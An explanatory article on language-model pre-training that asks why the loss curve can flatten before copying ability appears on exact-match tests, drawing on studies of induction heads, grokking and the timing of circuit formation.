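# Why a language model's training loss can level off before a capability such as copying appears

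## What training loss measures and how a capability is tested

A language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks, and in English they average four to five characters. During pre-training, the long first stage of training, the network processes a very large body of text. Its prediction at each position is compared with the token that actually follows, and its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are adjusted to make that token slightly more probable. No one specifies which skills the network should learn. If it learns grammar, arithmetic or how to repeat a name from an earlier page, it does so because the skill helps it predict the next token.

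Engineers track a language model's pre-training with a single curve, the training loss. The loss drops steeply at first and then becomes nearly flat, but the model can still be learning after the curve flattens.

### The loss as an average over tokens

For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the loss is

L = −(1/T) × Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, given everything before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

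Suppose the text so far is "The train to" and the next three tokens are "Leeds", "was" and "late". A model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.25 and 0.10. Their losses are 3.91, 1.39 and 2.30 nats, and the average is 2.53. If further training doubles the probability of "Leeds" to 0.04, the loss on that token falls by 0.69 nats, but the average falls by only 0.23 because the losses on the other two tokens have not changed. A real evaluation averages over millions of tokens, so a large improvement on a few of them may not noticeably change the average. For this reason, some researchers average over one type of token at a time.

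In each training update, the computer calculates the loss on a batch of text and changes the weights once, so the number of tokens trained on equals the number of updates times the tokens per batch. The Pythia models, which researchers use heavily because their developers published the whole course of training, were trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens per batch. Their 143,000 updates therefore cover roughly 300 billion tokens. Halving the batch size would double the number of updates for the same amount of text. An ability might depend on either the number of updates or the number of tokens.

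A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. Each Pythia run has 154: one before training starts, ten at doubling intervals up to update 512, and then one every 1,000 updates. Later checkpoints are about two billion tokens apart, so they can't date a change more precisely than that. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five model sizes, with the same settings but different seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, here the initial weights and how the text is divided into batches. With ten runs per size, researchers can start to distinguish regular features of training from accidents of a single run.

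### The floor under the curve

No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. If half of all writers in some situation would continue with "tea" and half with "coffee", the best possible prediction gives each word 0.5, and that costs 0.69 nats whichever word turns up. The average of this unavoidable cost over all positions is the entropy of the text. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the loss as a sum:

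loss = entropy of the text + average divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones

The second term is the reducible loss. It reaches zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones everywhere.

An observer sees the sum and not the two parts. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) makes the point bluntly: nobody can look at a model's loss on a word and know how much of it is inherent in the language without asking humans what else could have come next. What researchers do instead is extrapolate. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the model Chinchilla, fitted a formula to the final losses of more than 400 training runs:

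L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain with both unlimited. The fit put E at 1.69 nats per token. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot, fitted the same formula and got 1.82. They traced the difference to the original fitting procedure, which had stopped too early. If a model has a loss of 2.0 nats, its loss could still fall by 0.31 nats under the first estimate but only 0.18 under the second. The minimum loss remains uncertain in more recent work. For web text from August 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334.

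So a flat curve does not by itself show that the model has reached the floor. The loss normally levels off while a model is still learning, partly because of how it is plotted and partly because returns diminish. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens spreads its probability about evenly, so its loss starts near 10.4 nats, the natural logarithm of 32,000. On an axis tall enough to show that start, a fall of a tenth of a nat is barely visible. Returns diminish because, in the formula as Besiroglu and colleagues fitted it, the term that depends on data halves only when the amount of text grows between six and seven times. (The formula describes finished runs rather than progress within a run, but both typically have a long, slow tail.) Developers also rarely train to the end of this tail. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*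 that the most efficient use of computing power is to train a large model and stop well before convergence.

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) gives direct evidence of what happens in the tail. The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion weights and measured its loss separately for positions with little text before them and positions with a lot. The loss soon came close to its final value near the start of a passage, but improved much more slowly deep in a passage. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was gradually learning to use more distant text, and they call the effect small but significant. Copying is one way of using distant text, but they did not measure it separately.

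### What a capability test does differently

To test a capability, researchers give the model one kind of question and mark each answer right or wrong. BLiMP, a grammar test, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, one acceptable and one not. The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) track this score through training in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* because the loss alone does not show which abilities a model has acquired at a given stage.

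Tests of copying often use inputs unlike anything in the training text. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) string together 50 sequences of random tokens, each about 18 tokens long. They then repeat the first 12 tokens of one sequence at the end and let the model continue. The answer counts as correct if the model reproduces the 6 tokens that followed those 12 the first time. Because the tokens are random, the model has to look back at the earlier sequence to find them. In ordinary prose, it could often guess the end of a repeated phrase from general knowledge of English.

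A test's scoring matters as much as its content. Suppose a model gets each of the six tokens right with probability 0.5, independently. It completes the whole answer 1.6% of the time, which looks like no ability at all on a plot. At 0.9 per token, it succeeds 53% of the time. Between these two points, the loss on those tokens would fall with each improvement, while the accuracy would stay near the bottom for much of the way and then climb fast.

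### How a transformer copies

Copying means continuing a passage by reproducing what followed the same words earlier in the input. In the shortest case, the input reads A B … A, where A and B are any two tokens, and the correct next token is B. For example, a story might introduce a Mr Zorvik, whose name splits into the tokens "Zor" and "vik", and mention him again pages later. Because the name is invented, the training corpus doesn't show what follows the second "Zor", but the earlier occurrence shows that it is "vik". Copying one token like this is the simplest case of associative recall, which means retrieving the item that appeared with a given cue earlier in the input.

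Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each position in the text a transformer keeps a list of numbers that begins as a description of the token there, and each layer adds to it. Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions. For the current position, a head assigns a weight to every earlier one and brings over information from those with the most weight. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers complete the pattern:

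1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head reads, at every position, the token immediately before it. At the first "vik" it adds the information that the preceding token was "Zor".
2. In a later layer, an induction head acts at the second "Zor". It gives most weight to a position marked as preceded by "Zor", which is the first "vik", and raises the probability that "vik" comes next.

The induction head depends on the first step. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that before this step, the first "vik" and the second "Zor" have no information in common, so nothing could direct attention from one to the other. The circuit therefore needs two layers of attention, which is why Olsson and colleagues report induction heads in two-layer models but none in one-layer models. Once the model has produced "vik", that token becomes the new A, and the same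 two steps supply the token that followed it earlier. By repeating this rule about pairs of tokens, the model can reproduce whole passages.

The rule works for any tokens A and B, including random ones, and researchers use this to find the heads. They give the model a random sequence twice and measure how strongly each head attends, during the repeat, to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. This measurement is the head's prefix-matching score. To count as an induction head under the definition of Olsson and colleagues, a head with a high score must also raise the probability of the token it attends to.

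The evidence that this circuit explains what models do is stronger for small models than for large ones. Olsson and colleagues removed heads from small attention-only models and found that the models then made worse use of earlier text, which is causal evidence. For large models, they had mostly correlations. Models can also reuse their input through other heads, which copy whole words as units of meaning, as Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. When they disabled the token-level induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. Tests on random tokens measure verbatim copying, so a model that fails them may still make good use of a meaningful passage.

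### Grokking, and why pre-training is different

Lv and colleagues reported that copying appeared well after the loss had stabilized, and they likened this to grokking. The term comes from a quite different setting, where it meant sudden success on held-out examples long after a model has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, in which x divided by y is the number that, when multiplied by y, leaves remainder x on division by 97. They trained the network on half of the table's 9,312 entries, with each number represented by an arbitrary symbol, and kept the other half for testing. The network answered the training half almost perfectly within 1,000 updates. It had very little success on the held-out half before 100,000 updates, and it needed close to a million to catch up.

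Nanda, Chan and colleagues reproduced grokking with addition modulo 113 in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a network on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It fitted those pairs quickly but generalized to the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the same data. They worked out what the weights computed and found that the mechanism for correct addition had developed gradually before the accuracy jumped. The change may also look sudden partly because of how it is measured. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) relays the observation that grokking often looks much less striking on a plot of loss than on one of accuracy.

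Pre-training, unlike the division experiment, has no small training set that the model has fitted and no held-out set on which it visibly fails. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) stress in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* that a model sees most of its text only once, so each batch is new and the training loss is close to the loss on unseen text. In the division experiment, the loss on held-out equations rose from about update 100 to about update 100,000 before it fell again, and a plot during that stretch would have revealed the problem. Power and colleagues also found that the training and held-out curves stayed closer together with larger training sets, which gives little reason to expect the same delay in a model trained on billions of new sentences.

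Models do see some text more than once. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), most developers made a single pass before 2024 but now repeat scarce, high-quality text; the developers of OLMo 3, an open model, cap the repetition at four to seven passes. Most web text still gets one pass, and even seven is far fewer than 10,000. Zuo and colleagues also found that a model with 100 million weights largely lost its advantage on a passage it had already seen within one to five billion further tokens of training.

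The puzzle in pre-training is therefore a gap between two measurements of the same model, both on material new to it. The average loss on ordinary text has nearly stopped falling, while accuracy on a copying test is still close to zero and will rise later. Grokking was named for a different gap, the one between seen and unseen examples. One question is whether the ability to copy forms late or grows steadily without visibly changing the average loss or the score on an all-or-nothing test. Another is how much someone can learn about the model's abilities from the loss alone.

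## Pre-training runs that tracked copying alongside loss

In a short paper at the 2025 NAACL computational linguistics conference, Lv and colleagues trained language models from scratch and measured copying accuracy and loss over the same runs. They chose copying because many uses of language models depend on it. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model has to copy names, figures and phrases from them into its answer.

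"Language Models 'Grok' to Copy" reports that copying appears long after the loss has levelled off, that when it appears depends on the number of updates rather than the amount of text, and that induction heads form in shallow layers before deep ones. The paper compares each finding to grokking, though the comparison is less convincing than the measurements.

### The model and the test

The models follow the design of Llama, a transformer that Meta released in 2023, but are much smaller, with 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and 162 million weights. They trained on 40 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open collection of web pages, code, books and other text, in sequences of 1,024 tokens.

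The copying test uses 50 random sequences, a 12-token prompt and a 6-token answer. The sequences average 18 tokens, so an input is a little over 900 tokens long and just fits into the model's context. Lv and colleagues built 500 inputs and prompted the model with every fifth sequence in turn, which gives ten positions. The model has to look back more than 800 tokens for the earliest position and fewer than 20 for the last. They report accuracy averaged over all ten positions and, in most experiments, over three runs with different seeds. An average of 50% could therefore mean that the model copies perfectly from nearby and never from far away, or that it succeeds half the time at every distance.

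The test may also be harder than the simple A B … A pattern. The paper's printed example has the answer "ba717e". If the test strings consist of short tokens, the same tokens occur many times in one input, and a model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeats what followed it will often copy from the wrong place. To copy correctly, it would have to match several preceding tokens at once.

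### Ten billion tokens between the flat loss and the surge

The training loss levels off after about 5 billion tokens. Copying accuracy stays low until 10 billion tokens and rises sharply at 15 billion.

A levelled-off loss is normally still falling, so the paper goes too far in taking the flat loss as a sign that the model has fitted the distribution of its training text. In the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla runs, the part of the loss that depends on the amount of text shrinks by about a third when the text triples. The formula is only a rough guide to a single run, but it suggests that the model was improving noticeably between 5 and 15 billion tokens, and some of that improvement could have come from better copying.

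The all-or-nothing scoring probably adds to the delay. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that accuracy rose slightly later than other measures of the same ability, even when scored one token at a time.

### Updates rather than tokens

To separate the effect of more text from the effect of more updates, Lv and colleagues trained two more models from the same initial weights, one with batches half as large and one with batches twice as large. The reported batch sizes are 32, 64 and 128 sequences per processor, which with eight processors makes 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences per update. All three models acquired basic copying ability after about the same number of updates, around 38,000. The model with the largest batches therefore needed twice as much text as the middle model to reach the same accuracy, and the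 model with the smallest batches needed half as much.

The training loss followed the number of tokens instead. After the same amount of text, the three models had similar losses but widely different copying accuracy, because they had received different numbers of updates. This is arguably the paper's most important result for anyone who hopes to infer abilities from a loss curve. Unlike the delay of 10 billion tokens, it does not depend on a judgement about when a curve counts as flat.

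This result is limited because Lv and colleagues used the same learning rate for all three batch sizes. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and developers commonly raise it when they use larger batches. In a separate comparison at batch size 64, a higher learning rate made copying appear earlier and reach higher accuracy, so a large-batch run with a suitably higher rate might have needed fewer updates. Lv and colleagues similarly conclude that copying emerges once optimization reaches a certain intensity, which depends on both the learning rate and the number of updates.

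All three batches are also large. When Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences, induction heads formed after fewer updates with larger batches, but the effect was small beyond 128. Lv's smallest batch has 256. An update in this range may gain little from additional text, which could explain why the number of updates matters most. The rule that copying takes a fixed number of updates would probably fail with much smaller batches.

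### Figures that do not fit together

The paper gives conflicting numbers for when the surge happens. An update at the standard setting covers 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 524,288 tokens, so a surge at 15 billion tokens would come after about 28,600 updates. But the batch-size comparison puts the arrival of copying at about 38,000 updates. The table gives the values calculated from the stated settings.

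| Batch size per processor | Tokens per update | Tokens seen after 38,000 updates | Updates in 40 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 262,144 | 10.0 billion | 152,600 |
| 64 | 524,288 | 19.9 billion | 76,300 |
| 128 | 1,048,576 | 39.8 billion | 38,100 |

The two dates could be reconciled in several ways. Accuracy may start to surge near update 28,600 and be well established by 38,000. Update 38,000 is also almost exactly where the run with the largest batches uses up its 40 billion tokens, so it may only mark the last point at which all three runs can be compared. Or an update may have covered fewer tokens than the settings imply. The dates would agree at about 395,000 tokens per update, and using six processors instead of eight would give nearly that number. The main finding holds in every case, because the loss levels off at a third of the token count at which accuracy surges.

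The printed learning rate of 0.1 is almost certainly an error. The run used AdamW, a standard method for calculating updates, and a transformer would be very unlikely to train stably with it at that rate. For a Llama-style model with 130 million weights, Muckatira and colleagues used 0.0005, which is 200 times smaller. The learning rate affects when copying appears, so a researcher trying to reproduce the 15 billion figure would have to guess the setting. The stated model size is consistent with the architecture, since 12 layers of the stated dimensions, plus separate input and output tables for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, come to 162 million weights.

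### Induction heads from shallow to deep layers

Lv and colleagues also looked inside the model as it trained. For head H in layer L they define an induction score:

I(L,H) = Ā(L,H) × EP(L,H)

The factor Ā, which lies between 0 and 1, measures where the head attends. It is essentially the prefix-matching score, which the researchers calculate on a sequence of 100 random tokens given twice in a row.

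The factor EP measures whether the head copies what it looks at. It comes from the head's weights rather than from its behaviour on any input:

EP = Σᵢ λᵢ / Σᵢ |λᵢ|

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the product W_U W_O W_V W_E. Reading from right to left, W_E turns a token into the list of numbers the model uses internally, W_V and W_O are the head's weights for passing on information, and W_U turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The product therefore describes how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. Roughly speaking, positive eigenvalues mean that attending to a token raises the score of that same token. EP is 1 if all eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. A head with Ā = 0.6 and EP = 0.9 has an induction score of 0.54. A head that attends to the right place but doesn't raise the score of the token there has an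 induction score close to zero.

This calculation follows only the direct path from the head to the output. A Llama model has more attention and feed-forward layers between the head and the output, and these may strengthen or cancel the head's contribution. For this reason, Olsson and colleagues avoided eigenvalues in their larger study and defined induction heads by the heads' observed effect on repeated random text.

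During training, heads with high induction scores appeared first in shallower layers and later in deeper ones. The plot shows a single model, so chance could have affected the order, but it suggests that induction heads kept forming after the first ones appeared. If so, scores on a test that requires accurate copying over hundreds of tokens could stay near zero while the earliest heads were already working.

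### Dropout and weight decay

If copying resembles grokking, techniques that speed up grokking should also help a model learn to copy. Lv and colleagues tried two forms of regularization, which discourages a network from learning needlessly complicated solutions. The first, attention dropout, ignored a random 10% of the links between positions during training. The second, weight decay with a strength of 0.1, shrank every weight slightly at each update.

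With dropout, the surge came at 10 billion tokens instead of 15 billion, although accuracy fluctuated more during training. Both techniques raised the final accuracy, but the paper credits only dropout with an earlier surge.

This is useful to know for anyone training a model, but it's weak evidence about grokking. Dropout could help copying directly, because a model that cannot rely on any one link has a reason to develop several heads that do the same job. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments with addition modulo 113, regularization had a much larger role: without it, the network never generalized at all. Lv's baseline learned to copy without either technique. (This difference doesn't settle the matter, since the division network that Power and colleagues used as their main example also generalized without weight decay.)

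### Is late copying a form of grokking?

In grokking, the training set and the test set contain the same kind of question. Lv's models trained on web pages, books and code but were tested on random strings. A low loss on the training text does not mean that a model has fitted examples of the test task, so the surge in copying does not follow an earlier success on that task. For this reason, Li and colleagues consider the usual comparison of training and test performance invalid for language models. Muckatira and colleagues note that Lv's study does not use grokking's division between training and held-out examples.

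Their other two parallels are based on *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* by Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), who trained small transformers to combine facts. For example, a model trained on "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964" should be able to give the year in which Barack's wife was born. The training set contained all the single facts and some of the combined ones. A model showed grokking in the original sense, in which generalization comes long after the model fits its training data. It fitted the training set after about 14,000 updates, and until then it had never answered more than 9.2% of the held-out combinations correctly. It approached perfect accuracy on them after roughly 50 times as many updates.

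Wang and colleagues then changed the size of the training set while keeping the ratio of combined to single facts constant, and the speed of generalization did not change. Lv and colleagues see the same independence in their own finding that copying depends on the number of updates, not the number of tokens. But the two results disagree on what stays constant. Wang's group measured speed in epochs, which are complete passes through the training set. Because they used a fixed batch size, a set twice as large takes twice as many updates per epoch, so their larger sets needed more updates to reach the same generalization. Lv's models learned to copy after the same number of updates whatever the amount of text.

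The original grokking experiments make the parallel look even weaker. Power and colleagues trained networks to combine permutations of five objects. When the training set contained 25% to 30% of the table of possible combinations, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40% to 50%.

Wang and colleagues found that their model gradually built the second step of its reasoning in the upper layers during grokking. Before that, it had probably memorized the combined facts directly. Lv's deeper induction heads also developed late in training, but the resemblance is loose because many computations in a transformer build on the output of earlier layers, and there is no sign that Lv's deeper heads replaced a memorized solution.

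In an appendix to their grokking paper, Nanda and colleagues report training a two-layer transformer on random sequences in which one stretch of tokens occurs twice. The model had to predict the repeated tokens. In one version, it received new sequences at every update. Its loss dropped abruptly when induction heads formed, but the training and test losses fell together, so there was no grokking. In the other version, the model saw the same 512 sequences repeatedly. It memorized them first, while the test loss stayed high, and then the test loss dropped suddenly. The ability appeared abruptly in both versions, but only the small, repeated training set produced a long gap between training and test loss.

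Lv's pre-training is much closer to the version with new sequences. The blog post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier account of Nanda's project, sums up the conditions as "Grokking = Phase Changes + Regularisation + Limited Data", where a phase change is a sudden improvement in one ability during training. Copying in Lv's runs may well be a phase change, but without limited data, the mechanism that delays grokking is missing. The modular addition network first memorized its training data while a general solution grew alongside, and the test loss fell only when weight decay removed the memorized solution. A model can't memorize the answers to a test made of fresh random strings, so something else must explain why Lv's models learn copying late.

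The post's author speculates that a large model acquires many abilities in sudden steps at different times, and that the average loss looks smooth because it adds up all these small steps. If so, a late surge in copying needs no special relation to the flat part of the loss curve. It would be one of many such steps, and would stand out because Lv and colleagues tested for it.

### Copying in ordinary text may come much earlier

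Lv and colleagues tested copying only on random strings, so their runs do not show when the models began to copy in ordinary text. Other work suggests this happens much earlier. Olsson and colleagues tracked the "in-context learning score" on natural text, which is the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many passages. A model with a loss of 3.2 nats at the 50th token and 2.9 at the 500th has a score of −0.3. A more negative score means the model gains more from the additional text.

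Olsson and colleagues found that models with at least two layers acquired most of this advantage during a short phase early in training, when induction heads also formed.

That phase probably came well before the surge in Lv's runs. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to their own runs, and for Lv's batch size and context length it predicts that induction heads appear after roughly 780 updates, or about 0.4 billion tokens. So the model could probably repeat a name or a phrase in an ordinary document long before it could reproduce six arbitrary tokens from a list of 50 random strings.

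However, copying accounts for only part of the score, which also reflects other uses of earlier text, such as recognizing the topic or style. The score is also the difference between the losses at two positions, so it stays the same if both fall by 0.1 nats. Copying over long distances can therefore keep improving while the score stays flat, at least if the loss near the start of passages is falling at a similar rate.

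In Lv's runs, models were late to learn to accurately copy meaningless strings, often from far back in the input. This ability is narrower than copying in general, but a model needs it to repeat an order number, a web address or a cryptographic key from a document.

### How far one small model can be generalized

Lv's runs all use the same architecture, corpus and model size, but they are enough to disprove the claims that a language model whose loss has levelled off can no longer improve sharply on any test, and that models with similar losses always copy equally well. The runs used three seeds, so the late surge is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

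There is no reason to expect the surge to come at 15 billion tokens in a model with a hundred times as many weights or a different mixture of text. Even in this one small model, adding dropout moved it by 5 billion tokens, and changing the batch size or learning rate also moved it. Fifteen billion tokens is also a small part of most training runs, such as a twentieth of the 300 billion tokens in a Pythia run. If larger models learn to copy after a similar amount of text, they do so near the beginning of pre-training, and a developer who looks only at finished models would never encounter one that lacks the ability.

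## When copying circuits form, and how the choice of test moves the date

Other researchers have found that the circuit behind copying forms earlier than the surge Lv and colleagues saw at 15 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and saw induction heads form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. For their large models, that was the first one or two percent of training. The heads formed abruptly, and the trend in average loss changed at the same time.

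### A bump in the loss curve

Before this window, the models predicted the 500th token of a passage less than 0.15 nats better than the 50th. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in both small and large models. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply over the same stretch. The loss curve had been flattening, but it temporarily became steeper. Olsson and colleagues call this a bump, and it was the only place in training where they found that the curve didn't flatten steadily. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had no bump.

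The loss curve can therefore show a new ability, at least when the ability helps predict many tokens. Copying does, because repetition is common in ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues remark that the effect of learning arithmetic would be microscopic on the same curve.

They also looked at single tokens in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The last token of "Dursleys" became much easier to predict during the window, because the name had occurred before. The "Potter" in "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times earlier and the model now predicted it again. These improvements and setbacks partly cancel in the average loss, so it understates how much the model's behaviour has changed.

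To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the architecture. In a normal transformer, a head finds a position using a key computed from that position. In the altered version, each key blended the position's own key with the preceding one, doing what would otherwise require a previous-token head. One-layer models then gained the advantage from longer context that they had lacked, and deeper models gained it earlier. This is good evidence for small models. The large models had only about 15 checkpoints each, so the coincidence in timing is weaker evidence for them. Some other change, such as a general ability to combine heads across layers, might have occurred in the same window.

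### Predicting the date from batch and context size

Aoyama and colleagues (ICML 2026) asked whether they could calculate when copying circuits would form before training starts. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million weights on a billion tokens of web text, varying the number of sequences per batch and their length. They added six Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights, for a total of 35 usable runs.

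For each run they plotted the prefix-matching score of the best head over training. They fitted three straight segments to the curve, for the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau, and took the first bend as the moment of emergence. The dates follow a simple formula:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of updates, B is the number of sequences in a batch, and C is the context size in tokens. The numerator is about 574,000. In Lv's standard setting, B = 512 and C = 1,024, so the two factors in the denominator are about 10.1 and 73.5. The formula gives about 780 updates, or 0.4 billion tokens. Random-string copying surged after nearly 40 times as much text.

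Model size made no measurable difference to when copying circuits formed, across models from 50 million to 7 billion weights. But all the Pythia models used the same batch and context size, so above 350 million weights the effect of model size was tested at only one combination of the two.

The headline correlation of .986 between predicted and observed dates is for dates counted in tokens. Tokens equal updates times batch size times context size, so the predicted and observed dates both grow with the batch and the context, and this alone would produce a high correlation. A stricter test is to fit the formula on 28 models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. In five such trials, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

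The formula may also fail for very long contexts. In runs with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the heads sometimes formed later as the context grew. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context makes the right earlier token harder to find, though they say the cause is unclear.

### Which repetitions teach a model to copy

Induction heads are useful to a model only if repeated tokens tend to be followed by the same token as before. Aoyama and colleagues describe this with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is the share of those repeats that have the same successor as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B and the second E by F, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and the second F has no successor, so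 the reliability is 0.5.

The researchers generated artificial text from the pair statistics of real web pages, set the two quantities to chosen values in the second half of each sequence, and trained 60 small models. Induction heads formed only above a boundary:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

Reliability has to exceed about 0.37 when the frequency is 0.1, but only about 0.16 when the frequency is 0.9. The strength of the heads was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. This makes sense given the "Mrs Potter" example, since copying leads to wrong predictions when repeats are unreliable.

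The boundary doesn't apply directly to natural text. In 64-token stretches of the web corpus that the researchers used, average frequency is 0.17 and average reliability is 0.07. According to the formula, induction heads would need a reliability of about 0.30 to form, yet they form in models trained on such stretches. This is probably because the artificial text spreads its repetitions evenly over all tokens, while real text does not. In real text, a character's surname follows the first name almost every time, while the word after "the" keeps changing, so the average can be low even when many pairs are worth copying.

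In a separate experiment on natural text, the researchers varied the proportion of passages that contain a repeated pair. More repetition made the heads stronger but did not significantly change when they formed, and no heads formed when only 30% of passages had a repeated pair. The amount of text per update seems to determine when the heads form.

### Early heads do not mean a lower final loss

Larger batches made the heads form earlier, but they did not always lower the final loss. With the context fixed at 1,024 tokens and every run limited to a billion tokens, loss on held-out text fell as the batch grew from 4 to 64 sequences, then rose as it grew to 512. A larger batch leaves fewer updates within the token limit, and beyond some size the better quality of each update no longer makes up for the smaller number of updates.

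A plot of final loss against emergence date is therefore V-shaped. Two runs on opposite arms of the V can finish with the same loss even though one formed its induction heads much earlier. Aoyama and colleagues measured this loss on chunks of 64 tokens so that models trained on long contexts had no advantage. Short chunks give a model few chances to copy, so the plot might look different with longer ones.

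### A fixed number of updates, or a falling one?

According to the formula, doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates needed by about 23% and raises the number of tokens by about 55%. Lv and colleagues found instead that copying arrived after about 38,000 updates whatever the batch size. If their surge had followed the formula's exponent, and the middle run had reached it at 38,000 updates, the run with half the batch size would have needed about 49,000 updates and the run with twice the batch size about 29,000, a difference that would have been hard to miss.

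The conflict shrinks when the formula is set beside the dates that Aoyama and colleagues actually measured. They repeated several settings with three seeds, and three of these settings share a context of 1,024 tokens:

| Sequences per batch | Updates by the formula | Updates measured (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,800 | 3,210 |
| 128 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 780 | 810 |

As batch size grows from 16 to 128 sequences, the measured number falls faster than the formula predicts. From 128 to 512, it falls by only 16%, while the formula predicts 40%. A single exponent fits the whole range fairly well but is too steep for large batches. Lv's batches also covered a fourfold range, from 256 to 1,024 sequences, and a number that changed by 16% over that range could easily be mistaken for a constant.

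Aoyama and colleagues connect the flattening to a critical batch size, beyond which adding text to a batch hardly improves the estimate of how the weights should change.

These measurements alone aren't enough to settle this. After the first 100 million tokens, the study saved a checkpoint only every 100 million tokens, or about every 760 updates at a batch size of 128, and the figure of 970 was interpolated between two checkpoints. The runs were also short. At 512 sequences per batch, a billion tokens is only about 1,900 updates, and the learning rate would have fallen by more than a third from its peak by the time the heads formed. That could have delayed the heads in the runs with the largest batches and made the curve look flatter than it is.

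The two groups also dated different events. One looked for the first sign of induction in the best single head, and the other looked for a similar level of success on a demanding test. These events may not respond to batch size in the same way. In Lv's runs, the learning rate also took 2,000 updates to reach its peak, regardless of batch size. If it rose in a straight line, it would have reached only about 40% of its peak by update 780, so induction heads probably formed somewhat later in those runs than the formula predicts.

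### Several dates for one ability

Lv and colleagues report a second date for their model, based on its in-context learning score. The score settled at −0.5 nats after about 4,000 updates, or 1.85 billion tokens by their count. By that measure, the model had nearly all its advantage from earlier text after an eighth of the tokens it needed for the surge on random strings. They conclude that copying in the training text was saturated by then. A level score doesn't prove that, but the score, which is based on loss, did move long before the exact-match results.

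Aoyama and colleagues found a similar, smaller gap when they scored the same models on a single test in different ways. On repeated random sequences, they recorded how highly each model ranked the correct next token and how often that token came first. They fitted a separate formula to each measurement. With a batch of 512 and a context of 1,024, the formulas show the average rank starting to improve after about 630 updates and accuracy after about 1,180, nearly twice as many. The prefix-matching score starts to improve between the two.

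The correct token can climb from last place among 50,257 to second without changing the accuracy. In the run with 512 sequences per batch, the accuracy curve suggested that the model had failed to learn the task, although the average rank of the correct token had improved abruptly. But rank can mislead too. A model that merely came to favour any token already in the input would lift the correct one from around 25,000th place into the top 50, without being able to predict which of the 50 comes next. An early improvement in rank may therefore mark a step towards copying, and the later date given by accuracy isn't simply an error.

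### What exact match does to a gradual improvement

Lv's test is even stricter because all six tokens must be right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p⁶. The table compares p⁶ with the loss on one token.

| Probability of each token | Loss per token (nats) | Chance that all six are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | almost 0 |
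| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.89 |

From the first row to the last, a model's loss on these tokens falls by about 4.6 nats. About 85% of that drop has happened by the second row, where the test score is still 2%. Someone who looked only at the test would conclude that the ability appeared during the last 15% of the drop.

The calculation treats copying errors as independent, but they probably cluster, because a model that has found the right place for one token is likely to find it for the next. If a model either found the right passage or missed it entirely, a success rate of 0.7 per token would also be 0.7 for the whole answer. The calculation also assumes that the model samples its output. If the model always outputs its most probable token instead, p must be the share of positions where the correct token ranks first, which is less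 closely tied to the loss.

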